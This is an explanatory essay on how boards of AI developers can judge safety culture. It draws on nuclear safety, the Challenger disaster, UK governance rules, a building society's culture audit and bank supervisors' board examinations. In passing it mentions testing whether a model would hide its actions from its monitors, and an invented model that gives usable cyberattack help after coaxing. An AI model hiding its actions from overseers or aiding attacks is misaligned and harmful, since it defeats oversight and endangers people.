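# How boards can assess safety culture at AI developers

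## What safety culture is and what a board has to judge

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determines how much weight safety gets in an organisation's decisions. The term comes from nuclear power, and oil companies, airlines and hospitals have since adopted it. Banks use a similar term, risk culture, for the norms by which staff notice, discuss and take risks. AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and their boards now face the same questions about safety culture as these industries.

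Many members of these boards are part-time directors (in Britain, non-executive directors), who have no management job at the company and work for it some days a year. They can dismiss the chief executive, and they answer for what the company does, but they cannot normally check the technical work. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or would hide its actions from the people monitoring it, takes specialists, as does interpreting the results. So directors often hear that they should judge the people and habits behind the work: who runs the tests, how the company handles bad news, and whose view prevails when a test result threatens a deadline. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which proposes bringing the methods of older industries to AI, gives a reason for this approach, which is that senior managers make the major decisions about risk, but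 people several levels below them create and observe it.

### The term since Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Writers on nuclear safety began using it before anyone had settled its meaning or explained how to assess safety culture. The group tried to do both in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The IAEA has hardly changed this definition since. The 2016 wording, as given in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), only widens nuclear plant safety to "protection and safety".

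The definition covers reporting lines, budgets and rewards as well as attitudes. It also requires attention in proportion to how serious each hazard is, so a company that focuses on small hazards and neglects a grave one does not meet it.

Nobody can inspect a questioning attitude directly, so the group said an assessor should infer attitudes from the tangible evidence they leave. It also expected every organisation to answer a general description of good culture with "But this is what we do already". The 1991 IAEA report therefore ends with detailed questions for self-examination. In one of its examples, a plant stays shut for safety reasons and staff worry about the delay. Managers show their priorities in how they talk to staff about it, and the example carries over easily to AI.

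The concept has also been misused. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the IAEA's advisory group revised its own account of the disaster, moving the emphasis from the operators to the reactor's design and finding failings in regulation and management. *Digging deeper!* (Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues, 2017), a study of two German nuclear plants, reports similar complaints made later. Rollenhagen argued that talk of culture can hide shortcomings in the technology, and Hopkins found that practitioners reduce culture to the mindset of individual workers, who then get the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, objects to treating safety culture as a component that a company can install. Culture can make it legitimate for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot still has to do it. For a board, this means that a good culture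 makes a failed test more likely to be reported to the top of the company but does not make the model pass.

### Three levels and one launch date

Safety climate, which is easy to mistake for safety culture, is what employees say about safety at one moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) describes it as the atmosphere at a given time, which people are fairly conscious of and react to. Culture is deeper and longer-lasting, and guides how people behave. Climate scores might rise under a popular new manager or fall after redundancies without any change in the underlying habits.

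To examine those habits, the IAEA guidance uses a model by the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into three levels: visible practices (which he called artefacts), stated values and underlying assumptions. An invented case shows how they differ. An AI developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 20 May its safety team finds that the model, with a little coaxing, gives usable help with a serious cyberattack.

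When a model fails a test before launch, a director can see whether the company delays the launch. Visible practices like this are the easiest part of a culture to observe but the hardest to interpret. The company may delay because of the failed test or because it is short of chips. If it launches on time, managers may have ignored the test, or engineers may have fixed the fault in a week and tested again.

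The stated values are what people in the company say should happen. This developer has a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The developer promises in the framework not to release a model until the safeguards work. The chief executive tells staff that safety comes first.

The deepest layer of safety culture consists of assumptions that people take so much for granted that they rarely discuss them. Staff at one developer may assume that a failed test reveals a problem with the model, while those at another assume that the release date will hold and somebody will interpret the result to allow it. The second group may still sincerely admire the company's safety framework. Schein treats inconsistency as the useful clue to such assumptions, so if the policy promises delay and the dates never move, some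 unspoken belief is driving the behaviour. The IAEA guidance includes a likely candidate among its sample assumptions, that risks "have to be taken to achieve targets".

Schöbel and colleagues found an inconsistency of this kind at one of the German plants they studied. The plant had an error-reporting system that promised anonymity and freedom from sanctions. In a questionnaire, 41% of the staff who replied said that the practice of not blaming people for reporting errors fell well short of what it should be. Interviews showed that error reports were declining as a result, but did not make clear why the blame continued. In day-long workshops, staff traced it to the daily morning meeting, where the plant's top managers went over the previous day's disturbances and blamed individuals and departments for errors that nobody had reported. The managers saw the meeting and the reporting system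 as separate, and earlier attempts to fix the problem had dealt only with the reporting system.

This is good evidence that a questionnaire can locate a problem but miss its cause. The evidence for the method as a whole is weaker, because only 38% of the plant's members filled in the questionnaire, the interviewees were willing insiders, and the researchers judged the method's success largely by participants' opinions of it.

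### Silence and drift

Two further ideas explain how a company with decent people and a sound policy can still end up launching on 1 June.

Psychological safety is the shared belief that members of a group can ask questions, admit mistakes or bring bad news without being humiliated or punished. In the invented case, it determines whether the evaluator who saw the failure speaks up among people who want to ship. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* uses a related term, speak-up culture, and argues that it matters particularly at AI developers because staff may discover new risks by accident. Planned tests won't reveal such risks, so the company depends on someone choosing to report them.

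Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had openly documented erosion of the seals in the booster rockets, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how, by the night before the launch, the burden of proof had reversed, and those urging caution had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Nobody had to be reckless for this to happen, and the managers who approved the flight sincerely believed it was safe.

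Barkett and colleagues trace such drift to four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false comfort from past success, the weakening of independent oversight, and what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people with authority to act. They see all four at AI developers, where each release without a catastrophe lowers the standard for the next, and they conclude that a company can complete every safety process and drift anyway. Directors would therefore see a full set of completed procedures whether or not the company was drifting. All three of the paper's historical cases ended in disaster, so, as Barkett and colleagues concede, they cannot show how often drift ends that way.

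### Five sources of evidence

An assessor of safety culture can use five kinds of evidence. The least familiar is speak-up data, which means records of the concerns employees raised, how the company handled each one, and what happened to the people who raised them.

| Source | Levels it can reach | What it could add in the launch case |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Visible practices as staff perceive them; stated values | The share of staff who expect a failed test to delay a launch |
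| Interviews | Stated values; assumptions, if staff trust the interviewer | The evaluator's account of who telephoned after the failure |
| Observation | Visible practices; assumptions by inference, over time | Whether the launch meeting starts from the test result or from the date |
| Documents | Stated values; visible practices that leave a record | The policy's condition for release, next to the dated decision |
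| Speak-up data | Visible practices; a hint of assumptions where treatment and promises differ | Whether anyone objected, who replied, and where the objector works a year later |

Surveys are cheap and cover everyone, but they reach only the upper two levels, as Schöbel and colleagues point out. A fixed list of questions also misses dangers that neither the staff nor the people who wrote it have thought of. Interviews go deeper. The IAEA's *SCART Guidelines* (2008), written for its visiting safety culture review teams and since superseded, made interviews the main tool, partly to reach tacit norms and beliefs. The guidelines treat confidentiality as essential and state that what people say may not be very reliable.

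Documents are the easiest evidence for directors to obtain and for managers to prepare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. On risk culture, eight of the twelve scored 10% or less, while the chip maker Nvidia scored 75% for writing risk-aware practices into daily work. These scores measure written commitments, or stated values in Schein's terms, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from practice.

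A month without complaints may mean that little is wrong or that people are afraid to speak up, and a board cannot tell which from the count alone. This is a reason to triangulate, which means comparing surveys, interviews, observation and documents to see whether they agree. Disagreement is often the most informative result, as it was at the German plant.

### Where a part-time director stands

Most of what a part-time director knows about the company comes from its managers, who write the board papers and usually decide which specialists attend board meetings. Structural secrecy can arise even when everyone who shortens a report does so in good faith. The evaluator's forty pages on the cyberattack test become two pages for the head of safety, then one line on a slide for the board that reads "safeguards testing, some issues, on track".

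The chair normally sets the agenda, often with the chief executive, so managers influence what directors discuss as well as what they read. In its 1991 report, the IAEA expected nuclear safety to be an important item at board meetings. A standing item helps, though a board can spend an hour on it or approve it without discussion. Directors also belong to the culture they are judging. The IAEA guidelines extended the assessment "from the boardroom to the shop floor" and included board members.

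Some boards have a safety committee, a small group of directors who review safety matters in more detail than the full board can. Stelling and colleagues found that only three of the twelve frameworks included oversight by a board-level risk committee. The best-known example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 the chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee and it gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

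Some of its members can easily read a technical report. The chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The original members also included a retired general, a technology executive and a former general counsel of Sony. Directors elsewhere bring other experience. Anthropic announced the appointment to its board of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines.

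Even expert directors rely on managers for information. The Decoder reported that senior managers brief OpenAI's committee on the evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's framework also lets the committee require reports from the company's leadership, but a director has to suspect that something is missing before asking for it. In many industries, internal auditors give the board a separate check on what managers tell it. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve AI companies they assessed a score of zero on this point.

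Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee can request delays to a release until the company has added certain protections. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. A director on the committee would know, but everyone else, including staff, would have to infer it from what the company does. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asked that outsiders judge AI developers this way, by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

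## The UK Corporate Governance Code and its culture guidance

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a British regulator, writes the UK Corporate Governance Code, which sets standards for how the boards of listed companies should work. In 2018 the FRC gave boards a duty to assess and monitor their company's culture, and in 2024 it extended that duty. The Code covers culture in general, not just safety, but its history shows how ordinary boards respond when a regulator tells them to look at culture.

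The Code applies to companies listed in the UK, so it doesn't cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American. It doesn't cover private British companies either, although large ones must publish a statement of their governance arrangements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate governance FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies*.

Listed companies must apply the Code's broad principles and explain how they have done so. The more detailed provisions work on a "comply or explain" basis, according to the FRC's summary of the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024). A company may depart from a provision if it gives its reasons in the annual report, and investors then decide whether to accept them. One company kept an executive chair despite the provisions on a chair's independence and length of service, and described the checks it had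 put in place. The FRC praised this explanation in its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), which covers a random sample of 100 companies.

In that sample, 25 companies departed from at least one provision, down from 73 in the 2022 review. The number rose to 39 in the first review under the 2024 Code, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The most common departures concerned the chair's independence and tenure, and reviews of the board's performance. Culture was not among them, probably because a board can say that it monitors culture if it discusses a staff survey once a year.

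### How culture became the board's job

The FRC began examining corporate culture after the financial crisis and a series of mis-selling scandals. It interviewed the chairs and chief executives of large listed companies, and surveyed chairs, company secretaries and heads of internal audit. Its 2016 report, reproduced in part in *Corporate Culture and the Role of Boards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), defines culture as the "values, attitudes and behaviours manifested by a company" in its operations and its relations with stakeholders. In Schein's terms, this definition covers visible practices and values but not underlying assumptions.

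Only 14% of annual reports then discussed corporate culture, according to *FRC reinforces the importance of corporate culture*, the accountancy firm Deloitte's IAS Plus summary of the 2016 report. In the FRC's survey, 39% of respondents said ethics and culture was a full item on the board's agenda at least every six months. The FRC proposed no change to the Code at that point, but two years later it added a provision that boards should "assess and monitor culture".

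The 2024 Code adds that, from 1 January 2025, boards should assess "how the desired culture has been embedded", as the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes* sets out. If directors are not satisfied that behaviour across the business fits the company's purpose, values and strategy, they should seek assurance that management has taken corrective action. They should also explain in the annual report what they did, according to Clifford Chance's *Embedding culture under the UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024).

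The new wording requires a board to state the culture it wants and then check whether people's behaviour reflects it. However, the FRC leaves the choice of culture to the board. Suppose an AI developer's strategy is to release every model before its rivals. A workforce that treats the launch date as fixed would fit that strategy, and the board could truthfully report that culture and strategy were aligned. The provision helps with safety only if the directors have first made safety part of the culture they want.

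All this is arguably the chief executive's job. The 2016 report describes the chief executive as the person with the most influence over culture. Of the chairs surveyed, 89% thought their own role was influential or very influential, but only 54% thought the same of part-time directors. David Nish, who chaired Vodafone's audit committee, said "Boards don't create cultures" in the FRC's *Creating positive culture* (2021).

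In its 2016 report, the FRC argued for involving the board because it appoints and removes the chief executive, provides continuity while a culture slowly changes, and can be more objective than those who run the business from day to day. That distance is also a weakness, and the report acknowledges that part-time directors can find it difficult to learn enough about operations to challenge management. A better reason to involve the board is that the chief executive has too much influence over the culture to be its only judge. The report lists a dominant or long-serving chief executive among its warning signs, and few chief executives would report this about themselves.

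### What directors can look at

The FRC publishes guidance alongside the Code that includes examples of how boards might assess culture and questions they could ask, according to its *Corporate Culture*. In 2016 it planned to update its earlier guidance with what it learned from the culture project. The project's advice, as IAS Plus summarises it, is that no single indicator is enough, so boards must combine what human resources, internal audit, compliance, finance and the company secretary each know.

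Staff turnover figures are easy to obtain, but a company-wide average can hide heavy losses from the safety team. If an AI developer has 1,000 employees and a safety team of 30, ten resignations from that team add only one percentage point to the company's turnover, even though the team has lost a third of its people. Exit interviews may explain why they left, although people who want a good reference have a reason to withhold criticism.

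Survey results are more useful alongside evidence of behaviour. One suggested question for boards is how comfortable employees say they are with challenging and reporting bad behaviour, and whether any evidence shows that they do so. Speak-up reports and breaches of the code of conduct can provide part of that evidence, particularly if the board learns the reasons for the breaches. Another warning sign on the 2016 list is tolerance of minor breaches by star employees. At an AI developer, this might mean letting a celebrated researcher's models skip a required test. Internal auditors could find such cases by comparing the release records with the policy.

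When the FRC returned to the subject in 2021, it found that companies were collecting a lot of information about culture but often failing to combine it. Human resources might hold the exit interviews while internal audit holds the list of missed tests, and neither department sees the pattern. The findings came from roundtables, a questionnaire for investors and 24 interviews with chairs, chief executives and part-time directors, which together gathered the views of 140 professionals. Most of them came through professional bodies that were already supporting the FRC's work on culture, so the findings are informed opinion and do not measure how common the problem is. John Morgan, a part-time director of Pentland Brands, named a barrier that better data would not remove: "people telling what you want to hear".

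### Hearing from staff directly

The chairs and chief executives interviewed in 2016 all agreed that directors have no substitute for spending time in the business and talking to employees. The Code offers three ways to organise this, which companies can combine:

- a director appointed from the workforce, who sits on the board
- a formal advisory panel of workforce representatives
- a part-time director whom the board designates to engage with staff

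A company that uses none of these methods should explain what it does instead and why it considers that effective. Each method can give directors information that has not first passed through the managers who write the board papers. In the invented case of the 1 June launch, a director who met the evaluator could hear about the cyberattack test before it was reduced to one line on a slide. What the director heard would depend heavily on who chose the staff for the meeting and whether their manager was present.

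The designated director is the most common method. In the FRC's 2025 sample of 100 companies, about 60 had one and about 20 had a panel; 12 had both. The FRC gave no figure for directors appointed from the workforce. Fifteen companies used another method, most often sharing the task among all the directors. Only eight of the 15 explained why they thought their method worked. Another 16 companies did not make their method clear.

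Appointing a designated director does not guarantee that the director talks to employees. Sixteen of the companies that had one did not mention whether that person had engaged with employees during the year. Across the whole sample, 75 companies reported face-to-face contact between the board and the workforce, but only 25 gave any detail of the topics or the feedback. Some of the feedback was as thin as "employees expressed satisfaction working for our company". Three companies reported only that the board had summarised the issues staff raised and passed them to management with suggested actions. The FRC thought that even such a short account could show genuine engagement, and it is more informative than a list of site visits.

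The Code also makes the board responsible for reviewing the channel staff can use to raise concerns in confidence, and the reports that come out of it. In the FRC's 2025 examples, the estate agent Foxtons wrote that its board had improved the speak-up process and made staff more aware of it. The medical device maker Smith+Nephew wrote that a board committee receives a report on whistleblowing matters and trends. In the passages the FRC reproduced, neither company gave the number of concerns or described what happened to the people who raised them.

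### What companies report, and why so much of it is boilerplate

Critics say the culture provisions produce stock phrases that would fit any company. The FRC's own reviews largely support this criticism. In the 2024 review, according to KPMG, over 20 of the 100 companies disclosed a clear set of culture metrics and targets, and more companies than before reported progress against them. But reporting on how boards assess and monitor culture had declined.

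A year later, most companies in the sample mentioned embedding their culture, but many did so in generic terms. Most did not explain what their directors were doing to promote it. Several just repeated the Code's sentence about the board having satisfied itself that purpose, values, strategy and culture are aligned. In the 2026 review, the FRC found that companies too often reported what the board had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what had changed as a result. Deloitte's *Corporate reporting insights 2026* found that some boards did show how they used monitoring to confirm that the desired culture was embedded.

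Even the examples that the FRC held up as good practice don't give a reader enough information to judge a company's culture. The board of Haleon, a consumer health company, reviewed its culture in depth, covering strategy, operating model, process, people and reward. It produced a "road map" with milestones and measures of success. A shareholder learns from this that the board acted, but not what it found. Smith+Nephew listed the outcomes of embedding its culture as 92% employee engagement, an award from the polling company Gallup, and other favourable results. An engagement score measures climate, and a list of only favourable results would look much the same at a company with a hidden problem.

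Bland reporting on culture may reflect caution as well as laziness. Annual reports are public, and a board that discovered its engineers were hiding failed tests would have strong reasons to leave out the details. So neither bland reporting nor a vivid case study proves how well a board assessed its company's culture. In its annual reviews, the FRC judges what companies publish, whereas some bank supervisors examine the boards themselves.

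Companies' pay arrangements are harder to embellish than their statements about culture. Grant Thornton's *Governance is growing but is it growing in the right places* (2025) found that only 13% of companies used culture as a measure in annual bonuses and 6% in long-term incentive plans. This suggests that most boards are more willing to monitor culture than to tie pay to it. They may have good reason to hesitate, because a manager whose bonus depends on a survey score has a motive to pressure the people who answer the survey.

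### An internal audit of culture at Leeds Building Society

Internal auditors work for the company but outside the management line they inspect. The Chartered IIA (2024), their professional body in Britain, argues that they can give boards an independent assessment of whether a culture has been embedded. The institute has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the FRC has published a worked example as a case study, *Leeds Building Society*.

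Leeds is a lender owned by its members. Its chief internal auditor proposed auditing the whole culture, the board supported the idea, and the work took a year. The auditors found little guidance to follow, so they built their own method around six themes: tone at the top, risk culture, governance, value for members, aspirational values and what the lender called colleague advocacy. For each theme, they listed the controls they expected to find and the ones that existed, then sorted the controls into three groups for testing.

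"Enablers" were the processes and frameworks that supported the desired culture, and "drivers" were incentives such as recruitment, pay and performance management. The auditors could check most of these with ordinary audit methods. "Belief" meant what staff actually felt and did, and the auditors had to talk to people to assess it. At an AI developer, the written condition for releasing a model would be an enabler, a bonus for launching on time would be a driver, and staff expectations about whether a failed test would delay the launch would come under belief.

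The team interviewed about 200 people (15% of the workforce), from board members to branch staff, individually or in focus groups. It promised them confidentiality. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and participants scored their own answers from 1 to 6. Participants also placed the society's culture on a 16-point scale from "exacting" to "exonerating". The auditors then asked every board member where the culture was on that scale and where it should be.

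This last step is the cleverest part of the design because it lets the audit test the directors' own view. If the board scores the culture at 5 and the branches score it at 11, the directors learn that their usual sources are misleading them. The method also compares documents with interviews, which few companies in the FRC's reviews describe doing.

The auditors reported to the board in 2015. In response, the chief executive started a programme of changes, and the society shared the results and planned actions with all staff. The audit team began developing indicators for its 2016 audits, to be used in a culture scorecard for the board. The case study omits the scores and gives no evidence that the culture later improved, so it shows that a mid-sized lender can carry out such an audit but not that the audit found the right problems. The auditors were also employees who would continue to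 work with the people they interviewed.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, issued an *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025) on 15 December 2025. It takes effect on 15 December 2026, a date IIA Switzerland (2026) repeated in July. The requirement sets a minimum standard for assessing a company's controls over behaviour. According to the institute's newsletter, *Tone at the Top* (2025), it applies to stand-alone culture reviews and to other audits in which behaviour affects the outcome. An auditor who checks how an AI developer approves releases might therefore have to look at how people behave in the approval meeting as well as whether they signed the form.

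In its press release, *The Institute of Internal Auditors Releases Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025), the institute said the requirement turns the audit of culture into a structured assessment of behaviour-related risks. Auditors can document and defend such an assessment, but it may have less depth, because the institute defines organisational behaviour by observable actions, decisions and dynamics between people, while the Leeds team also looked for beliefs. The requirement binds auditors, not boards, so it changes nothing at a company without internal auditors.

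## How bank supervisors examine boards: the Netherlands and Australia

A bank supervisor has more power over a board than the FRC or an internal auditor. It can interview the directors, read the minutes of their meetings and sit in on a meeting to watch how they treat each other. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has examined boards in this way since 2010. Outsiders can learn how its method works, but DNB keeps its findings on individual firms confidential. Australia's banking regulator, by contrast, published a report of more than 100 pages in 2018 on the culture of the country's largest bank.

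### Why the Dutch central bank looked beyond the figures

Before the 2008 financial crisis, DNB mostly checked whether banks had enough capital and liquid assets, and whether their controls met the rules. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, DNB's 2015 book for supervisors in other countries, explains why the crisis changed this. DNB had come to think that the problem was less banks' governance structures than how directors and managers behaved within them, and that more rules would not be enough to fix it. It also hoped to spot problems earlier, because a board can make decisions badly for years before any loss appears in the accounts.

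The book's main example is the rigging of Libor, an interest rate that banks used to price loans and mortgages around the world. Rabobank, a Dutch bank fined €774 million, described the employees responsible as rotten apples and said it had dealt with them. DNB pointed out that poor leadership or badly designed incentives may have encouraged those employees, in which case removing them would leave the cause in place.

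DNB recruited specialists in behaviour and culture, and its teams include psychologists, lawyers and people with business backgrounds. They work alongside the examiners who supervise each firm day to day. In one case, those examiners asked for help with a mid-sized firm that kept breaking the rules even after a fine and a clearer role for its risk managers. They said there was something about how people there behaved that "we can't figure out or grasp". Sceptics inside and outside the central bank asked whether it was going beyond its remit and doing the work of consultants.

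### The iceberg model

DNB pictures culture as an iceberg with three layers. The visible tip is behaviour, especially how people make decisions, lead and communicate. Group dynamics, the patterns of trust, rivalry and deference within a group, lie below the waterline. Mindset is the deepest layer and is roughly what Schein, whose work DNB drew on, called underlying assumptions.

DNB replaces the middle level of Schein's model, stated values, with group dynamics. This suits the study of a board because stated values sound similar across companies, and an examiner can learn more from who defers to whom.

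In the invented case of the 1 June launch, the chief executive might open the meeting by repeating the date (behaviour). Nobody who depends on the chief executive then mentions the failed test (group dynamics), because everyone present assumes that launch dates do not move (mindset). A rule that the chief executive must speak last would change the behaviour but might not change the assumption.

### An examination, step by step

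DNB chooses firms by risk. A sector-wide analysis may point to a firm, or its regular examiners may notice something wrong. The team reads about the firm's business, committees, incentives and staff surveys, and then settles on a question. At one large firm, the question was whether the management board or the supervisory board was really in charge. (Dutch financial firms have both: executives sit on the management board, and a separate supervisory board of part-time directors oversees them.)

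Next, the team picks one important decision, such as a merger or a new product, and traces how the firm reached it. This is probably the most useful part of the method for other boards to borrow. Most directors will say they welcome challenge, but if an examiner asks who opposed a particular takeover and what happened next, they have to describe an objection or admit that there was none. At an AI developer, the examiner could ask the same questions about a recent launch.

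The team then meets the management board to explain what it is looking for. DNB acknowledges that this meeting is awkward, because the examination depends on people being open about sensitive matters, yet the firm has no choice about taking part. One board member called it "a charged relationship".

For the chosen decision, the examiners read the minutes, the scenario plans and the analysis that the board received. Board members also complete a self-assessment on topics such as their social skills and how much they reflect on their own conduct. Some struggle with it, and a few have referred DNB to their CVs or replied that they did not understand the questions. DNB usually insists on an answer. It suspects that many directors rose through technical ability and have had little practice examining how they work with others.

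Interviews are the core of the method. The examiners ask members of both boards, and some staff, what they did in the chosen decision and compare the answers with each person's formal role. They also listen for recurring words. At one firm, board members often mentioned "respect", so the team asked each of them what it meant. The team concluded that the members were still getting to know each other and were too polite to criticise plainly, and treated this as a risk. The examiners can also survey staff at lower levels on how they see the firm's leaders.

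Finally, two examiners attend a board meeting. They note who speaks, how often, whose remarks change the conversation and whom the chair overlooks, and pay little attention to the subject under discussion. At one meeting, the chief executive and the finance chief whispered to each other while the chair spoke. The chief executive sat at arm's length from the table with folded arms, and another member stared at the ceiling. Afterwards, all the members admitted there was an atmosphere of distrust.

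One objection to observing board meetings is that people behave better when a supervisor is watching. Alex Wynaendts, who was chief executive of the insurer Aegon when DNB observed its board, said that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". But a chief executive may be poorly placed to notice that others are holding back. DNB accepts that one meeting cannot support major conclusions. It often observes the board late in the examination and finds that the meeting reinforces what the other evidence suggested. This timing risks bias, because examiners who have already heard that a chief executive is domineering are likely to interpret the meeting that way.

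DNB tries to control for such bias. Each interviewer sorts the findings alone before the team compares them, and the team accepts a pattern only if several instruments support it. Supervisors who took no part in the examination then challenge the conclusions, both before and after the team reaches its verdict. Some of them come from another regulator, the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets.

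The verdict is red, orange or green. Green means no intervention is needed for now. Orange means the firm should change over the medium term, with guidance from DNB. Red means the firm needs to change at short notice, and DNB will use its formal powers to make that happen.

DNB tells the board what the risk is, expects it to act and later checks whether it has, but does not design the solution. Firms often ask DNB to describe the right culture, and it refuses because it considers that the firm's responsibility. The FRC also leaves the choice of culture to the board, but DNB sets minimum requirements. For example, it regards groupthink as a risk on any board, whatever culture the firm says it wants.

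### What DNB found in Dutch boardrooms

DNB assessed about 30 banks, insurers and pension funds in 2011 and 2012, and had carried out more than 50 assessments by 2015. Most of the assessments concerned senior management, and more than half of the boards assessed had serious problems with their culture. DNB often examined firms it was already worried about, so this share can't be assumed to hold for all boards.

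DNB's *Leading by example*, a summary of the early assessments, reports that many chairs preferred a dominant style. Some gave their own view at the start of the meeting, which discouraged debate. Others let everybody speak and then announced a conclusion that ignored what they had heard. DNB calls this pseudo-facilitation. It would be hard to detect from documents, because the minutes would record a full discussion.

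Board members often kept their disagreements to themselves. Boards appeared unanimous, worked towards consensus and avoided difficult subjects. Some senior supervisory board members equated their long experience with a critical mind. Open conflict was no better. One management board complained that its supervisory board was out to "grill" it, and the supervisory board found the managers defensive.

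DNB found it remarkable how few firms had organised any critical discussion at the top. Where directors did challenge each other, it was often because of who happened to be on the board, and this can stop when one or two people leave. In some cases a board gave too little thought to the risks of a decision, and the firm lost money.

The suggested remedies are to appoint a devil's advocate or to split a complex decision across two or three meetings. At the first meeting, members only gather facts and points of view. At the second they compare scenarios, and if necessary they hold a third to decide. If a board split the decision on the 1 June launch this way, directors would hear about the cyberattack test at the first meeting, before anyone was allowed to argue for a date.

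### The European Central Bank's guidance

The European Central Bank (ECB), which oversees more than a hundred large banks in the euro area, also supervises their governance and risk culture. It regards weaknesses in these areas as early warnings of trouble and sometimes as the root cause, according to Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024).

In July 2024, the ECB published a draft guide to replace a supervisory statement from 2016. Banque de France's *ECB consults on governance and risk culture* (2024) describes it as a set of expectations and good practices, with an emphasis on diverse and effective boards. Under the draft, banks should define their values, expected behaviours and "collective mindset", which includes factors that DNB's iceberg model places below the waterline.

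The ECB (2024) concluded that banks' progress had "not generally been sufficient", despite years of supervisory attention. It promised to intensify its scrutiny and to use all its supervisory tools where banks had not dealt with earlier findings. It invited comments until October 2024, with a final guide to follow.

### The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) announced an inquiry into the governance, culture and accountability of Commonwealth Bank. The government's financial intelligence agency had just taken the bank to court over repeated breaches of anti-money-laundering law. Earlier scandals included the mis-selling of credit card insurance and the use of an outdated definition of a heart attack in other insurance policies.

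APRA appointed John Laker, Jillian Broadbent and Graeme Samuel to the panel that wrote *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018). Broadbent was an experienced company director and Samuel had chaired the competition regulator. Laker had chaired APRA until 2014, so the five years under review began while he was still in charge of supervising the bank. Staff from APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman did much of the fieldwork.

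The inquiry was a very large exercise in triangulation, which the panel completed in a little over six months. It combined:

- more than 90 interviews, including 15 that the panel itself held with current and former directors and top executives
- a survey of nearly 10,000 staff, of whom about 6,000 replied
- eleven confidential focus groups, with about 110 managers chosen at random
- more than 10,000 documents, including board papers, minutes and emails

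The team also analysed the chief executive's weekly messages to staff. The messages focused on customer satisfaction, financial success and pride in the bank's values, and rarely mentioned risk management.

### What reached the board

The bank's internal auditors gave its controls against money laundering their worst rating, red, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In 2015 they noted that work on a problem from 2013 had not progressed because nobody was responsible for it. In 2016 they found that significant issues from both earlier audits were still unresolved.

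Members of the board's audit committee did not routinely receive these reports, and apart from the chair they rarely asked for them. They relied on a summary by the internal auditors, which the head of audit and the committee's chair talked them through. The committee, which described its own approach as a "light hand on the tiller", did not normally require the managers responsible for fixing the faults to appear before it, and it did not insist on prompt follow-up.

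The risk committee knew even less. When the audit committee discussed the second red report in August 2015, it did not formally ask the risk committee to consider what the findings meant for the bank. The risk committee's papers did not reflect how serious the matter was until November 2016. Its members who did not also sit on the audit committee could not remember receiving any red report on the subject. The bank had given the two committees some members in common so that information would pass between them.

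This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy. The panel did not find a systemic problem in what managers told the board, but it did find cases where good news crowded out bad. In one, an update to the audit committee on an outside review included essentially only the positive findings.

Directors also found it hard to challenge executives and risk experts. Interviewees described the executive team as highly intelligent and somewhat intimidating. The chair of the risk committee and the chief risk officer were both respected experts who worked closely together, and other participants came to think that the real discussion had taken place before the meeting. The two were experts mainly in financial risk, whereas the bank's problems were in operations and compliance. An AI developer's board could make the same mistake if it relied on a distinguished machine learning researcher to judge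 security or misuse.

### How success and good scores dulled the questions

The panel's best-known conclusion is that continued financial success "dulled the senses of the institution". The panel found a widespread belief that the bank was well run and conservative about risk. Directors shared this belief, and the board's annual reviews of its own performance supported it. Some interviewees called the audit committee "world class", but the panel judged its practice well below the industry's.

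The bank had also ranked first among Australia's four major banks for customer satisfaction for five years. An executive told the inquiry that these scores were the only thing that drew spontaneous applause at internal events. But the scores were averages, so they did not show that a small number of customers had serious complaints that the bank was slow to resolve. Neither the board nor its risk committee received figures on complaints.

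Staff placed great weight on good intentions. Nearly 80% of the senior leaders interviewed about culture said that they or their colleagues had acted with good intent. The panel thought people used good intent to excuse poor results and to avoid asking whether the bank managed its risks competently.

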